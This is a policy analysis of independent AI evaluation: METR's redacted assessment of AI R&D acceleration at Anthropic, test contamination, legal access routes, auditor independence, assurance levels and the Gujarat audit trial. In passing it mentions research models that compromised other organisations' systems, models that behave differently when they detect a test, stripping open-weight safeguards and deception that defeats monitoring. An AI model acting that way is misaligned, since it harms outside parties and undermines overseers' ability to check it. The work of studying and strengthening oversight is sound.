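METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, is the most detailed result so far from this kind of access. It examines whether AI is speeding up the development of better AI. If it is, dangerous abilities could arrive sooner than regulators expect, and outsiders would have trouble detecting the speedup.

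According to Bot Mutiny, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for just over eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. The data covered both released and unreleased models, but *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased models or to Anthropic's internal systems.

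METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate draws on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the score had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave results between 1.1 and 2.9.

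When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models. Understated earlier figures would make the acceleration look larger than it was, which is an important reason to doubt the headline number. Scores on the benchmarks were also close to the maximum, and METR was uncertain how far improvement on them carried over to real-world work.

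METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, but called this estimate substantially uncertain. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life". According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

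Access to private documents also allowed METR to check Anthropic's public wording. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a factor above two plausible. Using figures from the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

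METR agreed in a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low. But it thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its own early-warning threshold by then. Outsiders who had read only the public report would have had little reason to suspect this.

Readers cannot check most of the reasoning, however. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. It said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still share its highest-level conclusions about risk and disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. METR published a table of important evidence that it could and could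 not discuss. The missing material included key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

METR acknowledged that the public therefore had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. Bot Mutiny reports two other disclosures by METR. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how the company divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had also declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

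These disclosures and METR's willingness to criticise Anthropic's wording are reasons to trust its honesty. They cannot show that it interpreted the hidden evidence correctly, and METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR also notes that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that this pressure can shape evaluations even where formal independence rules exist. A regulator could reasonably use the assessment as informed expert opinion and plan for anything from a modest speed-up to a threefold one, but it should not treat "twice as fast" as a measurement that others have confirmed.

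### Publishing when some results are secret

Anthropic has a serious reason for its redactions, since details that help competitors build stronger models could make a race between companies more dangerous. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and an outside reader cannot tell which motive mattered more. A network could reduce this problem by publishing in stages and giving the full evidence to someone outside the company.

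1. **A plan before testing starts.** The plan would list the claims under examination, the access promised and the results that would count against the company. Readers would then notice if a check disappeared, as the one on computing power did at Anthropic, without having to rely on the evaluator to mention it.
2. **The methods.** Other experts need to know how many times evaluators ran each test, how they scored it and how hard they tried to bring out the behaviour. The evaluators can describe a biological test in general terms without printing its questions.
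3. **Combined results.** A success rate with its uncertainty, grouped by type of task, is usually safe to publish even when the individual answers are not. The British institute's comparison of open-weight and closed models at hacking is useful to policymakers, although it gives attackers no working method.
4. **A sealed full report for the AI office.** Officials could read the redacted evidence and publish one sentence stating whether it supports the conclusions. METR's readers would have learned a good deal from such a sentence.
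5. **A public log of redactions.** Each entry would give the general subject, the reason, who asked for the redaction, when it expires, and whether the missing material affects a conclusion. METR's table already does part of this.

Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators publish detailed reports at least every quarter. The company would have a narrow right to redact, but the evaluator would have editorial control. The evaluator would raise serious or unresolved concerns with the company's board or another oversight body, and with a government body when other mechanisms have failed. In the EU, it would be better to send the AI Office the full report every time. If officials see the evidence only when an evaluator escalates, the evaluator has to risk its relationship with the company to inform them.

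A court may order a company to hand over a confidential report. Charnock and colleagues cite a case in which an American court ordered Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. Companies may limit evaluators' access because they fear that a frank assessment will be used against them. The same paper mentions exit clauses, which would let a developer withdraw before evaluators publish their findings. A network should refuse these, since companies would be most likely to use them when the findings were bad. A short delay while the company fixes a security flaw is much easier to justify. If METR had published the flaw in Anthropic's monitoring before it was fixed, someone could have used the information to avoid detection.

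### The cost of publishing test questions

Publishing a test's questions and answers can also spoil the test, because they may end up in a later model's training data even if nobody intends it. The model can then score well by reproducing memorized answers.

Suppose a model can really solve 60% of the problems of a certain kind. A network publishes a test of 200 such problems, and the next version of the model memorises a quarter of the answers without otherwise improving. Its expected score is then

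0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 100% = 70%

The network might report a false ten-point improvement. To detect this, it could keep a second set of 200 equally hard problems secret and compare the scores. The standard error of the difference would be about 4.7 points, so a ten-point gap would be just large enough to suggest a leak. If the model had memorised only 5% of the answers, the expected gap would be two points, and the network would need about 4,800 problems in each set to detect it with the same confidence.

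Keeping the test questions secret would prevent outsiders from finding mistakes in them. The network could let a second evaluator inspect the questions. It could also replace some of them every year and publish the retired ones with the models' answers. Companies would need to agree not to keep the network's queries or train on them, because testing a closed model sends the questions to its developer.

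### Legal routes to access

Every agreement between companies and evaluators described above is voluntary. EU law already contains a stronger model for researchers who study social media. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers apply to a national regulator for data that would help them study systemic risks in the EU or a company's measures against them. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge.

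If the regulator approves the researchers and their request, the company must provide the data. It has 15 days to ask for a change, on the grounds that it does not have the data or that access would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets, and it must propose an alternative. Article 40 also entitles qualifying researchers, including some at nonprofits, to data that is already public on a platform. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

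This system would appeal to a network mainly because a regulator decides who gets access and the company has to justify an objection. But Article 40 was written for platforms. It could help researchers study how AI-generated content spreads on social media, or how a chatbot affects its users if the Commission designates the service as a very large search engine. It does not entitle anyone to a model's weights, its training checkpoints or a version without safeguards. The AI Act gives independent researchers no equivalent right, so creating one would probably require new legislation.

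Protection for good-faith testing would be a more modest step. In 2024 NTIA, an American government agency that advises on communications policy, reported that researchers who probe an AI system may face claims that they infringed copyright, broke a contract or circumvented the company's terms of service. Some respondents to its consultation proposed a safe harbour, a rule that would shield research into AI risks from such liability. To be useful to a network, the rule would also have to stop companies from closing researchers' accounts, and researchers would have to report dangerous flaws privately before publishing them. A safe harbour would make public testing safer for researchers, but it would not give them access to anything the company keeps private.

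Other rules require outside assessment but leave the choice of assessor largely to the company. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice commit to using qualified independent external evaluators. Illinois' SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law. Neither rule gives an evaluator a right of access to a company that has chosen someone else.

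Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, and can request access to the model through technical interfaces or to its source code. This is the strongest legal route to access for a network's members in Europe. But they would be carrying out the Commission's evaluation, and the article gives them no right to publish the results.

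The AI Office is also considering what embedded evaluators should be able to do, though so far it is only collecting opinions. For its workshop in January 2027, the European Commission has asked what access they should have to internal-only models, training data, usage logs and incident records, and whether companies should notify them of new training methods. It also asks on what grounds a provider might redact or delay a report, and for how long. The Commission's definition of embedded evaluation requires employee-like access, which Transluce's pilot, by its own description, does not provide. If the Office relied only on embedded assessments that met this definition, companies would have a reason to give evaluators more access.

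### What a network could test without a contract

The network could do useful work even if no company gave it access. It could learn the most from open-weight models, because testers can examine their internals and retrain them without permission. It could measure how cheaply someone can remove their safeguards, or whether they behave differently when they detect a test. The leading open-weight models are only months behind closed ones at hacking, so the results would also give a rough idea of what closed models could do months earlier. They would not show how a particular company trains or supervises its own models.

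For closed models, the network could run the same public tests every month and publish any sudden changes in the results, since companies can alter a product without announcing it. It could send identical requests to several companies' models to compare their safeguards, and check public claims about accuracy or refusals. It could also use benchmark scores for released models to compare progress across companies, as a rough outside check on estimates like METR's.

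In *Who checks what AI can do?*, published in *Science*, Holz credits OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta for disclosing that their research models had compromised other organisations' systems, but points out that nobody outside those labs could discover, reproduce or verify what had happened. A network without a contract could have tested the companies' released models every day in the summer of 2026 and still known nothing about the incidents until the companies announced them.

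## Who decides what is tested, by which methods and by whom?

Even when evaluators have access to a model, someone has to decide what to test, which methods to use, who does the testing and what happens when a company disputes a result. An independent network could set its own agenda and choose its own methods in public. Another body should approve evaluators, because the network would be an evaluator itself.

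### Catastrophic risks or everyday harms?

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that AI providers still decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that nobody compels them to disclose those decisions. She suggests that a public taxonomy could make the choices visible without dictating them.

The AI Office has a fairly narrow agenda. Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets it evaluate a general-purpose model to check compliance when the information it has requested is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. An independent network could look at anything, so it would have to choose what to examine, and experts disagree about how to make that choice.

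One camp wants to focus testing on catastrophic risks from frontier models, such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of control. These harms could be irreversible, so society might not be able to learn from the first case. Testing for them also takes rare skills and access to unreleased models, whereas regulators can already investigate a biased hiring tool. The breaches of summer 2026 strengthened this argument, because the dangerous behaviour began in companies' own tests, where no customer could have noticed it.

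In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) object that this focus leaves out harms that already occur in ordinary use. Independent verification organizations are private bodies that a public authority approves to assess AI systems. Kalkar and colleagues argue that whether a model needs such an assessment depends on how people use it. For example, the same model may draft emails and screen job applicants, and perhaps only the screening needs an outside evaluation. An employer deciding whether to use the model for hiring learns little from a test of its hacking ability.

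They also object to letting developers define which dangers matter. They report that Anthropic floated a draft bill under which the American government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, one that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. A benefits system that wrongly accuses thousands of people of fraud could fall well below that threshold. Such systems can also be hard to examine. Michigan's unemployment agency relied on an outside developer for data about its algorithm and failed to give the state auditor complete and timely answers.

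Two of the paper's authors organise a project that tests AI in real-world use, so they have an interest in a wider agenda. But the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* also warns that badly designed assessment could neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public.

Counting expected victims does not resolve the disagreement. Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects 2% of 500,000 applicants a year, which harms 10,000 people, and a new model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a power cut that affects 10 million. Both have 10,000 expected victims, so the choice of which to test depends on how serious each harm is, how much a test would reduce it, and whether anyone else is already looking into it.

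On those grounds, a network for high-impact models should spend most of its effort on severe risks, which few others can test for. It should also reserve a fixed share, perhaps a quarter, for harm in ordinary use. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk supports this, since it includes effects on fundamental rights and on society as a whole. Even Brundage and colleagues' proposal for frontier auditing covers addiction to AI and the facilitation of self-harm.

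Kalkar and colleagues want lawmakers, not evaluators, to decide which uses require an evaluation. The criteria would include how severe and reversible the harm is and how vulnerable the affected people are. That is sensible for compulsory evaluations, which impose costs on companies. A network that chooses its own tests can have more freedom, but it should publish its proposed topics each year and invite the AI Office, companies and affected groups to comment, without giving any of them a veto.

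### Does the test support the claim?

A test is reliable if repeating it gives roughly the same result. It is valid for a claim if the result gives good reason to believe that claim. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) distinguish internal validity (whether the testers have correctly identified what produced the result) from external validity (whether the result holds outside the test). They also want evaluations to be reproducible and portable, so that other organisations can repeat and use them.

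A reliable test can still be invalid. Suppose the network wants to know whether a model would help beginners do difficult laboratory work. It gives the model 500 multiple-choice biology questions ten times, and the model scores between 91% and 93% every time. The test is reliable, but it measures knowledge of biology, however many times it is repeated. Beginners often fail in a laboratory because they contaminate a sample or misjudge a step, and the score is weak evidence of whether the model would prevent these mistakes.

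An uplift study, which compares people who use the model with people who do not, would be more valid. The network could randomly give 100 of 200 beginners access to the model and set all 200 a harmless task that needs similar skills. Suppose 12 of the 100 people with the model succeed, and 10 of the 100 without it. The difference is two percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −7 to +11, so the model may have made no difference or may have doubled the success rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real increase from 10% to 20%, the network would need about 200 people in each group.

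Uplift studies are slow and expensive, so the network would also need benchmarks. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* covers both methods, from design to documentation. Benchmarks can show cheaply which models to put through an uplift study, but the network should report only that a model answers biology questions better, not that it makes beginners more dangerous.

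### Plans and replication

Evaluators who examine enough results will find something alarming by chance. If they check 20 behaviours, and each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

assuming that the checks are independent. An evaluator who reports only the alarming result will mislead readers, as will a company that reports only the reassuring ones.

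A plan published before testing would make this kind of selection visible. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the plan specify the version of the system, its intended use and the people it affects. Evaluators could change the plan later if they documented and justified the change. They would also report planned tests separately from exploratory ones.

Exploratory testing is still necessary, because nobody can register a test for a failure they have not imagined. Brundage and colleagues say that loosely structured red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour in any way they can, is essential for finding new kinds of failure. The network could register a new test to check any surprising red-teaming finding, rather than treat the finding as established.

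Replication can then catch mistakes that a plan would not prevent. If another team reruns the same test on the same version of a model, it may find a coding error or careless scoring. If it writes new tasks for the same claim, it can learn whether the result depended on the original questions. Either team needs to know how the original evaluators ran the model. Guidance from the international network of government institutes, published by UK AISI, therefore covers the settings used to generate answers and the criteria used to score them. It also covers elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's full ability. If one team tries much harder than another, their results are not comparable.

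Findings also go out of date. Kalkar and colleagues note that leading companies release models about two months apart, and argue that a finding should apply only to the version and use that evaluators examined. The network could not repeat every test six times a year, so it would have to decide in advance which changes to a model justify retesting.

### When "insufficient evidence" is the right answer

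The uplift study of 200 beginners cannot show whether the model is dangerous or safe. Kalkar and colleagues would let evaluators report "insufficient evidence" in such cases and when a company withholds information. Otherwise a company might pass because evaluators never saw the records that would have made it fail.

A report should explain why evidence is missing. If a study was too small, a larger one is needed, but if a company refused to hand over records, the refusal may itself be a warning sign. Brundage and colleagues say that auditors should draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as financial auditing standards already allow. In either case, an AI office should not treat "insufficient evidence" as a pass, because companies would then have a reason to prefer that finding to a clear answer.

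### Four levels of assurance

Confidence in an evaluation also depends on how much the evaluators had to trust the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which they call preliminary.

| Level | Time and access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions and some internal information | Dangerous abilities that appear in standard tests | Intentional concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
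| 2, moderate | Months; internal documents, staff interviews and partial access to model internals | Carelessness and selective reporting of good results | Sophisticated fraud and hidden training runs | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years; full access to all models and the right to examine any decision | Most concealment and large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
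| 4, very high | Continuous; several teams, surprise inspections and checks on computing hardware | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion techniques that nobody has foreseen | Several million dollars a year |

The proposal recommends level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 its authors thought level 3 might become feasible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, if large investments began soon. They call their cost estimates highly uncertain. Many of them work for organisations that would carry out such audits, which is a reason for some caution about how much auditing they recommend.

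METR's autumn assessment at Anthropic, which used staff interviews and internal data, came closest to level 2, but it covered only the speed of AI research and not the company's safety practices as a whole.

Assurance levels help readers see what a reassuring result does not cover. A three-week test may find no dangerous hacking ability in one model, but it cannot show that the company has no stronger model in internal use. The levels also help a network decide how to spend its money. At these prices, $3 million would buy five to ten evaluations at level 1 or about three at level 2. A network should choose the level 1 evaluations if it is looking for early signs across the industry, and the deeper level 2 evaluations if it is investigating a particular company's claims.

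### How the AI Office would score evaluators

The AI Office's proposed system would score the qualification and independence of the external evaluators whom providers engage under the EU's Code of Practice. Qualification covers knowledge of the relevant risk area, such as biology or cybersecurity, and skill in evaluating models.

The European Commission says in its report of 21 October that experts at the July workshop gave positive feedback on the proposal but raised concerns. They asked for clarification of the scoring system and suggested how to score financial and managerial independence. The Office responded during the workshop and in writing, and says its views may change as the field develops.

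The European Commission excluded from the workshop's scope both members of the Scientific Panel and the experts it can appoint under Article 92. Those experts must meet separate criteria in Article 68, so a high score would not entitle a network's members to work for the AI Office.

With a single combined score, an evaluator with a serious weakness could still outrank one without it. If the Office weighted qualification and independence equally, an evaluator with 95 points for qualification and 30 for independence would average 62.5 and rank above one with 60 points for each. A minimum score on each part would prevent expertise from compensating for a conflict of interest.

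Independence is also hard to define precisely. Bak-Coleman identifies several gaps in AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for evaluators. The standard's employment check does not cover recent jobs, past consulting or pending job offers, and it does not expressly prevent a company's competitor from controlling the evaluator. Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator who receives a lucrative job offer from the company they are evaluating, and an evaluator without an offer might still hope for one.

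Strict independence rules could exclude many of the few people who can do the work. Brundage and colleagues note that many frontier AI experts own shares in the companies. They would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in a company they audit, and would require everyone else involved to disclose their holdings. Recent employees could contribute to a narrow technical task without leading the audit. In other industries, independence rules treat an auditor as worryingly dependent on a client that provides 10% or 15% of its annual fees. AI auditors may find it hard to stay below that share because there are so few frontier companies.

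Qualification is easier to test directly. Kalkar and colleagues suggest borrowing a method from forensic laboratories, where examiners are tested on samples whose correct answers the organisers already know. An AI evaluator could receive a model with a planted fault and try to find it. Where possible, organisers would hide the test among ordinary work so that the evaluator could not make a special effort for it. Kalkar and colleagues would also limit each approval to particular kinds of work, because skill in assessing classroom tutors does not qualify an evaluator to assess hacking.

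### The American laws of 2026

Four state laws enacted in 2026 take different approaches. The California entries below are based on the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) and the legislative summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The other entries are based on Kalkar and colleagues.

| Law or proposal | Who approves evaluators | Is evaluation compulsory? | Which risks count | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
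| California SB 813 | Government Operations Agency | No | Risks from AI systems or models generally | Agency must write its criteria by 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | The same agency keeps a register of auditors | No, but auditors must register before doing audits that the law covers | Not specified | From 1 January 2029 |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Department of Consumer Protection, for up to five organizations | No | Risks and harms under state standards | Pilot enacted in May 2026 |
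| Illinois SB 315 | No authority named; auditors must be competent and financially independent | Yes, every year for large frontier developers | Catastrophic risks | From 2028 |
| Great American AI Act (federal draft) | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Draft provides for audits twice a year | Catastrophic risks | Draft released in June 2026 |
| FRONTIER AI Act (federal bill) | Department of Commerce | Yes, twice a year for very large frontier developers | Catastrophic risks | Introduced in July 2026 |

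None of the enacted laws both requires evaluation and provides for official approval of the evaluators. Illinois requires audits but names no authority to approve the auditors. California will approve verification organizations, but no developer has to hire one. Kalkar and colleagues describe 2028 as the deadline for Californian organizations to obtain approval, but the law only requires the agency to write its requirements and procedures by then and sets no date for the first approval.

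SB 813 lets an evaluator accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses if the payment does not depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending evaluators that take into account conflicts of interest, false statements and lapses in cybersecurity. AB 1405 forbids registered auditors from seeking a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier draft would have required a 12-month gap between auditing a company and working for it, in either order. The legislature replaced that requirement with a general ban on interests that could reasonably impair an auditor's independence, which is more flexible but harder to enforce.

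Legal protection for companies that pass is a further difficulty, because strong protection would encourage them to look for the most lenient evaluator. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early draft of the bill would have made courts presume, unless someone proved otherwise, that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care. The final law is a considerable improvement because it makes an audit relevant in a lawsuit but not conclusive. Connecticut still offers verified companies some "evidentiary support" in civil cases.

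The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, relies on voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. That deadline falls a month before minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due. Kalkar and colleagues warn that this kind of self-regulation could weaken independent verification.

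### When a company disputes the result

Evaluators make mistakes, and a false accusation could do a company serious damage. A fair procedure could combine the proposals of Kalkar and Brundage and their colleagues:

1. The company reads a draft, corrects factual errors and supplies any evidence that the evaluators missed.
2. The evaluators complete the report. The company then fixes each problem or explains in writing why it disagrees.
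3. The evaluators retest whatever the company says it has fixed.
4. If a technical dispute remains, a panel of other evaluators reviews it. Anything they cannot resolve stays visible in the record.

Showing a company the draft prevents some errors, but it also gives the company a chance to press for softer wording. The evaluators should log every change after the company saw the draft and give the reason for it. They should also warn the AI Office of any serious danger at once, because a dispute over the draft could last for weeks.

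Retesting can let a bad system pass by luck. A faulty system with a 20% chance of passing a test has about a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³) of passing at least one of three independent attempts. Evaluators should retest only after the company has changed something, and publish the number of attempts. They should also use new questions, because the company may have corrected only the answers it knew were wrong. Kalkar and colleagues would have them check that the repair has not caused new problems elsewhere.

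Neither the company nor the original evaluators should choose the panel. Kalkar and colleagues adapt the idea from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which can require an independent expert to review a financial firm. Anthropic and the British institute disagreed about why newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5. Such a panel could have examined the question in 2026, though it might not have settled it. The AI Evaluator Forum wants companies to let evaluators publish how their conclusions differ from one another's and from company staff's, which would be more informative than a forced compromise.

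Disputes about access need a different procedure, because technical experts cannot compel a company to hand over records. Kalkar and colleagues propose an arbitration authority with binding powers. A network without legal powers would have to write arbitration into its contracts or ask the AI Office to demand the information.

### Should the network also approve evaluators?

A network that both evaluated models and approved other evaluators would have a conflict of interest. It could favour organisations that used its methods, or reject those that competed with it for staff and contracts. It might also hesitate to withdraw approval from an evaluator whose results it had relied on. If its own evaluation went wrong, as the British institute's did in July 2026, it would have to review its own approval.

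Kalkar and colleagues say that the body approving evaluators should not conduct evaluations itself. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a separate clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators. An approving body can keep its testing skills by rerunning parts of other people's evaluations as a quality check, without publishing verdicts on models. This addresses the strongest reason to combine approval and evaluation, which is that people who never test models soon lose the ability to judge evaluators.

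In Europe, the network should evaluate models and leave the approval of evaluators to the AI Office, which is already developing a system for scoring them. The Office also has a conflict of interest, though a milder one, because it can evaluate models itself and might mark down an evaluator who had contradicted its results. Evaluators should therefore be able to appeal to someone outside the Office. The network could advise on the scoring criteria but should not vote on them, since the Office would also use them to judge the network.

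This division of work could change if capable evaluators became plentiful but outsiders could not tell which evaluators were good. The network might then be more useful approving evaluators than testing models, but it would have to stop its own evaluations first.

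## Who should pay for it?

An independent network should draw on several sources of money, because anyone who supplies most of a tester's income can influence its work by threatening to stop paying. The riskiest arrangement is for a company to choose and pay the people who test its models. A mix of public money, compulsory industry fees and donations would be safer, provided the network also had a financial reserve.

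### When the tested company chooses its tester

Credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis are the standard example of this problem. Investors relied on rating agencies to tell them how likely a security was to default, but the banks that created the securities chose and paid the agencies. Kalkar and colleagues describe how a bank that failed to get AAA, the top rating, from one agency could go to another. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated AAA in 2006 were eventually downgraded.

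The agencies also underestimated the chance that house prices would fall across the whole country at once, so fees were not the only cause. But *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two studies that suggest incentives mattered. In one, an agency's internal monitoring team judged complex securities more accurately than its more commercial ratings team. The other compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

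A simple inequality describes the pressure on an AI evaluator. Let V be the profit it expects from future work for a client, and d the amount by which a critical report lowers its chance of getting that work. Let q be the chance that someone detects an overly lenient report, and P the evaluator's loss if that happens. Honesty pays better than leniency only when

q × P > d × V

Suppose an evaluator expects future work worth €2 million, and a critical report would halve the chance of getting it. Honesty costs the evaluator €1 million on average. If a lenient evaluator would lose €5 million when caught, honesty pays only if the chance of being caught exceeds 20%. Many evaluators care about more than money, but a system that relies on this is fragile.

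Six companies agreed under the White House accord to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, but this does not remove this pressure, because a company that hires its own auditor can also replace it.

### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence that different payment rules can make testers more honest comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. From 1996, highly polluting plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution three times a year and report to the state regulator. An audit often cost less than taking the measurements would have, which suggests that some auditors never took them.

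Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly placed about half of the plants under new rules, which had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees in the first year. Plants under the old rules reported paying about 24,000 on average.
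3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' received more money.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in chimney smoke, but 59% exceeded it in the repeat measurements. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

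Average pollution from the plants also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations, almost entirely because the dirtiest plants cleaned up. The size of this effect is less certain than the change in reporting, because a few plants under the old rules had extremely high readings. Limiting their influence reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed.

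Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test the four parts separately, so they tested them as a package. The trial therefore cannot show whether random assignment would have worked without repeat measurements, or whether central payment mattered at all. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus began, which suggests that auditors became more honest, but this comparison is over time and was not randomised. Better auditors do not explain the main result, since audit firms that worked under both sets of rules reported more truthfully under the new ones.

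Random assignment and central payment greatly reduced d in the inequality, because a plant could no longer dismiss a critical auditor. The repeat visits raised q. The higher fee may have raised P by giving auditors more to lose if the regulator barred them.

Gujarat began assigning auditors at random across the state in 2015. Software now matches auditors to plants and each plant pays a fixed price, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* by J-PAL, the research centre the four economists work with. So companies can still pay for their own audits, as long as they don't choose the auditor or negotiate the price.

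### How far the trial applies to AI

The basic conflict of interest is the same, but three differences make the Gujarat rules harder to apply to AI.

Pollution is easier to measure a second time than some of the things AI evaluators assess. The engineers typically visited ten days after the auditor and tested for the same chemicals at the same place. A second team could check an AI benchmark score in much the same way. It would be far harder to check METR's estimate of how much AI has sped up research at Anthropic, which is based on interviews, confidential records and judgement. In a case like that, a bonus for agreeing with the second team could reward evaluators for guessing the team's answer.

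AI also has far fewer testers and companies than the trial, in which between 34 and 42 audit firms took part each year. Only a handful of organisations can evaluate a frontier developer, and excluding those with conflicts of interest might leave only one or two for a random draw. Learning a company's systems takes weeks. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors have high start-up costs of this kind, but these would give an evaluator and a company more time to grow close.

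The plants also had reason to fear their regulator. It often threatened to close the worst polluters or cut off their electricity but was much more lenient with small violations, which probably explains why the dirtiest plants improved most. Honest AI evaluations would have less effect on companies if the AI Office rarely acted on them.

Despite these differences, the trial is good evidence against letting a company pick its evaluator. It is less useful for deciding how to finance a network that chooses its own tests, because such a network could fear losing its whole budget, not just one client.

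### Research grants

Research funders already pay for much of the science behind evaluation. Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, invited proposals in 2025 for ways to predict new abilities in general-purpose models and to assess risks such as help with biological weapons or hacking. The European Commission's *Assessment methodologies for General Purpose AI capabilities and risks* set terms that suit a network well. Projects had to produce example benchmarks and make their results openly available unless they had a legitimate reason not to.

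A larger call is open until 18 March 2027. Ideal-ist's *EU Frontier AI Initiative*, a guide for applicants, lists a single grant of €44 million. The winning project must train a frontier model, make such models cheaper to run and study their safety. A network that joined would be testing its own partners' product. It would also have to wait, because Ideal-ist expects the grant agreement in about November 2027, nearly two years after the Commission first published the call in December 2025.

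Britain's AI Security Institute also gives grants. Its Challenge Fund, launched in 2025 with £5 million, offers up to £200,000 per project. Its Alignment Project, which supports research on keeping advanced AI under control, had grown to £27 million by early 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. A network that depended on these grants might hesitate to criticise the institute after an accident like the one in July 2026. It could also be taking a developer's money through a public body.

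Research funders mostly have power over the choice of subject rather than the findings. The bigger problem is that when a three-year grant ends, the project's engineers leave and nobody updates its tests, although new models keep appearing. Grants are therefore a good way to pay for inventing a test but not for running it every month.

### A core public grant

A core grant pays for an organisation's general work rather than a particular project. It could support the permanent secretariat, the forecasting cycle and a small team of testers. The EU sets its spending in seven-year plans, and the next one starts in 2028. A line in that plan could give a network secure funding for an unusually long time.

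A ministry or parliament that pays for a network gains leverage over it. It can cut the grant after an embarrassing report, or keep the total the same and attach more conditions. *HEI Annual Report 2025* (2025) shows something like the second possibility at the Health Effects Institute, an American nonprofit that studies air pollution. In a year, the institute's income from the Environmental Protection Agency's main air pollution grant fell from $4.3 million to $2.2 million, while its income from the agency's contracts for energy research rose from $2.4 million to $5.1 million.

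The agency therefore gave slightly more money overall but much less for the institute's central programme. Timing may explain part of this, and there is no sign in the accounts that the agency was punishing anyone. An award listed by HigherGov, which tracks American public grants, also supports the institute's research plan for 2025 to 2030. But a network in the same position would have to move staff from work it had chosen to projects its funder wanted.

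If a core grant stops altogether, the secretariat is at risk first, because few other funders like to pay for administration. Several governments could share the grant to make this less likely. The legislation could also require a year's notice of any cut.

### Compulsory fees

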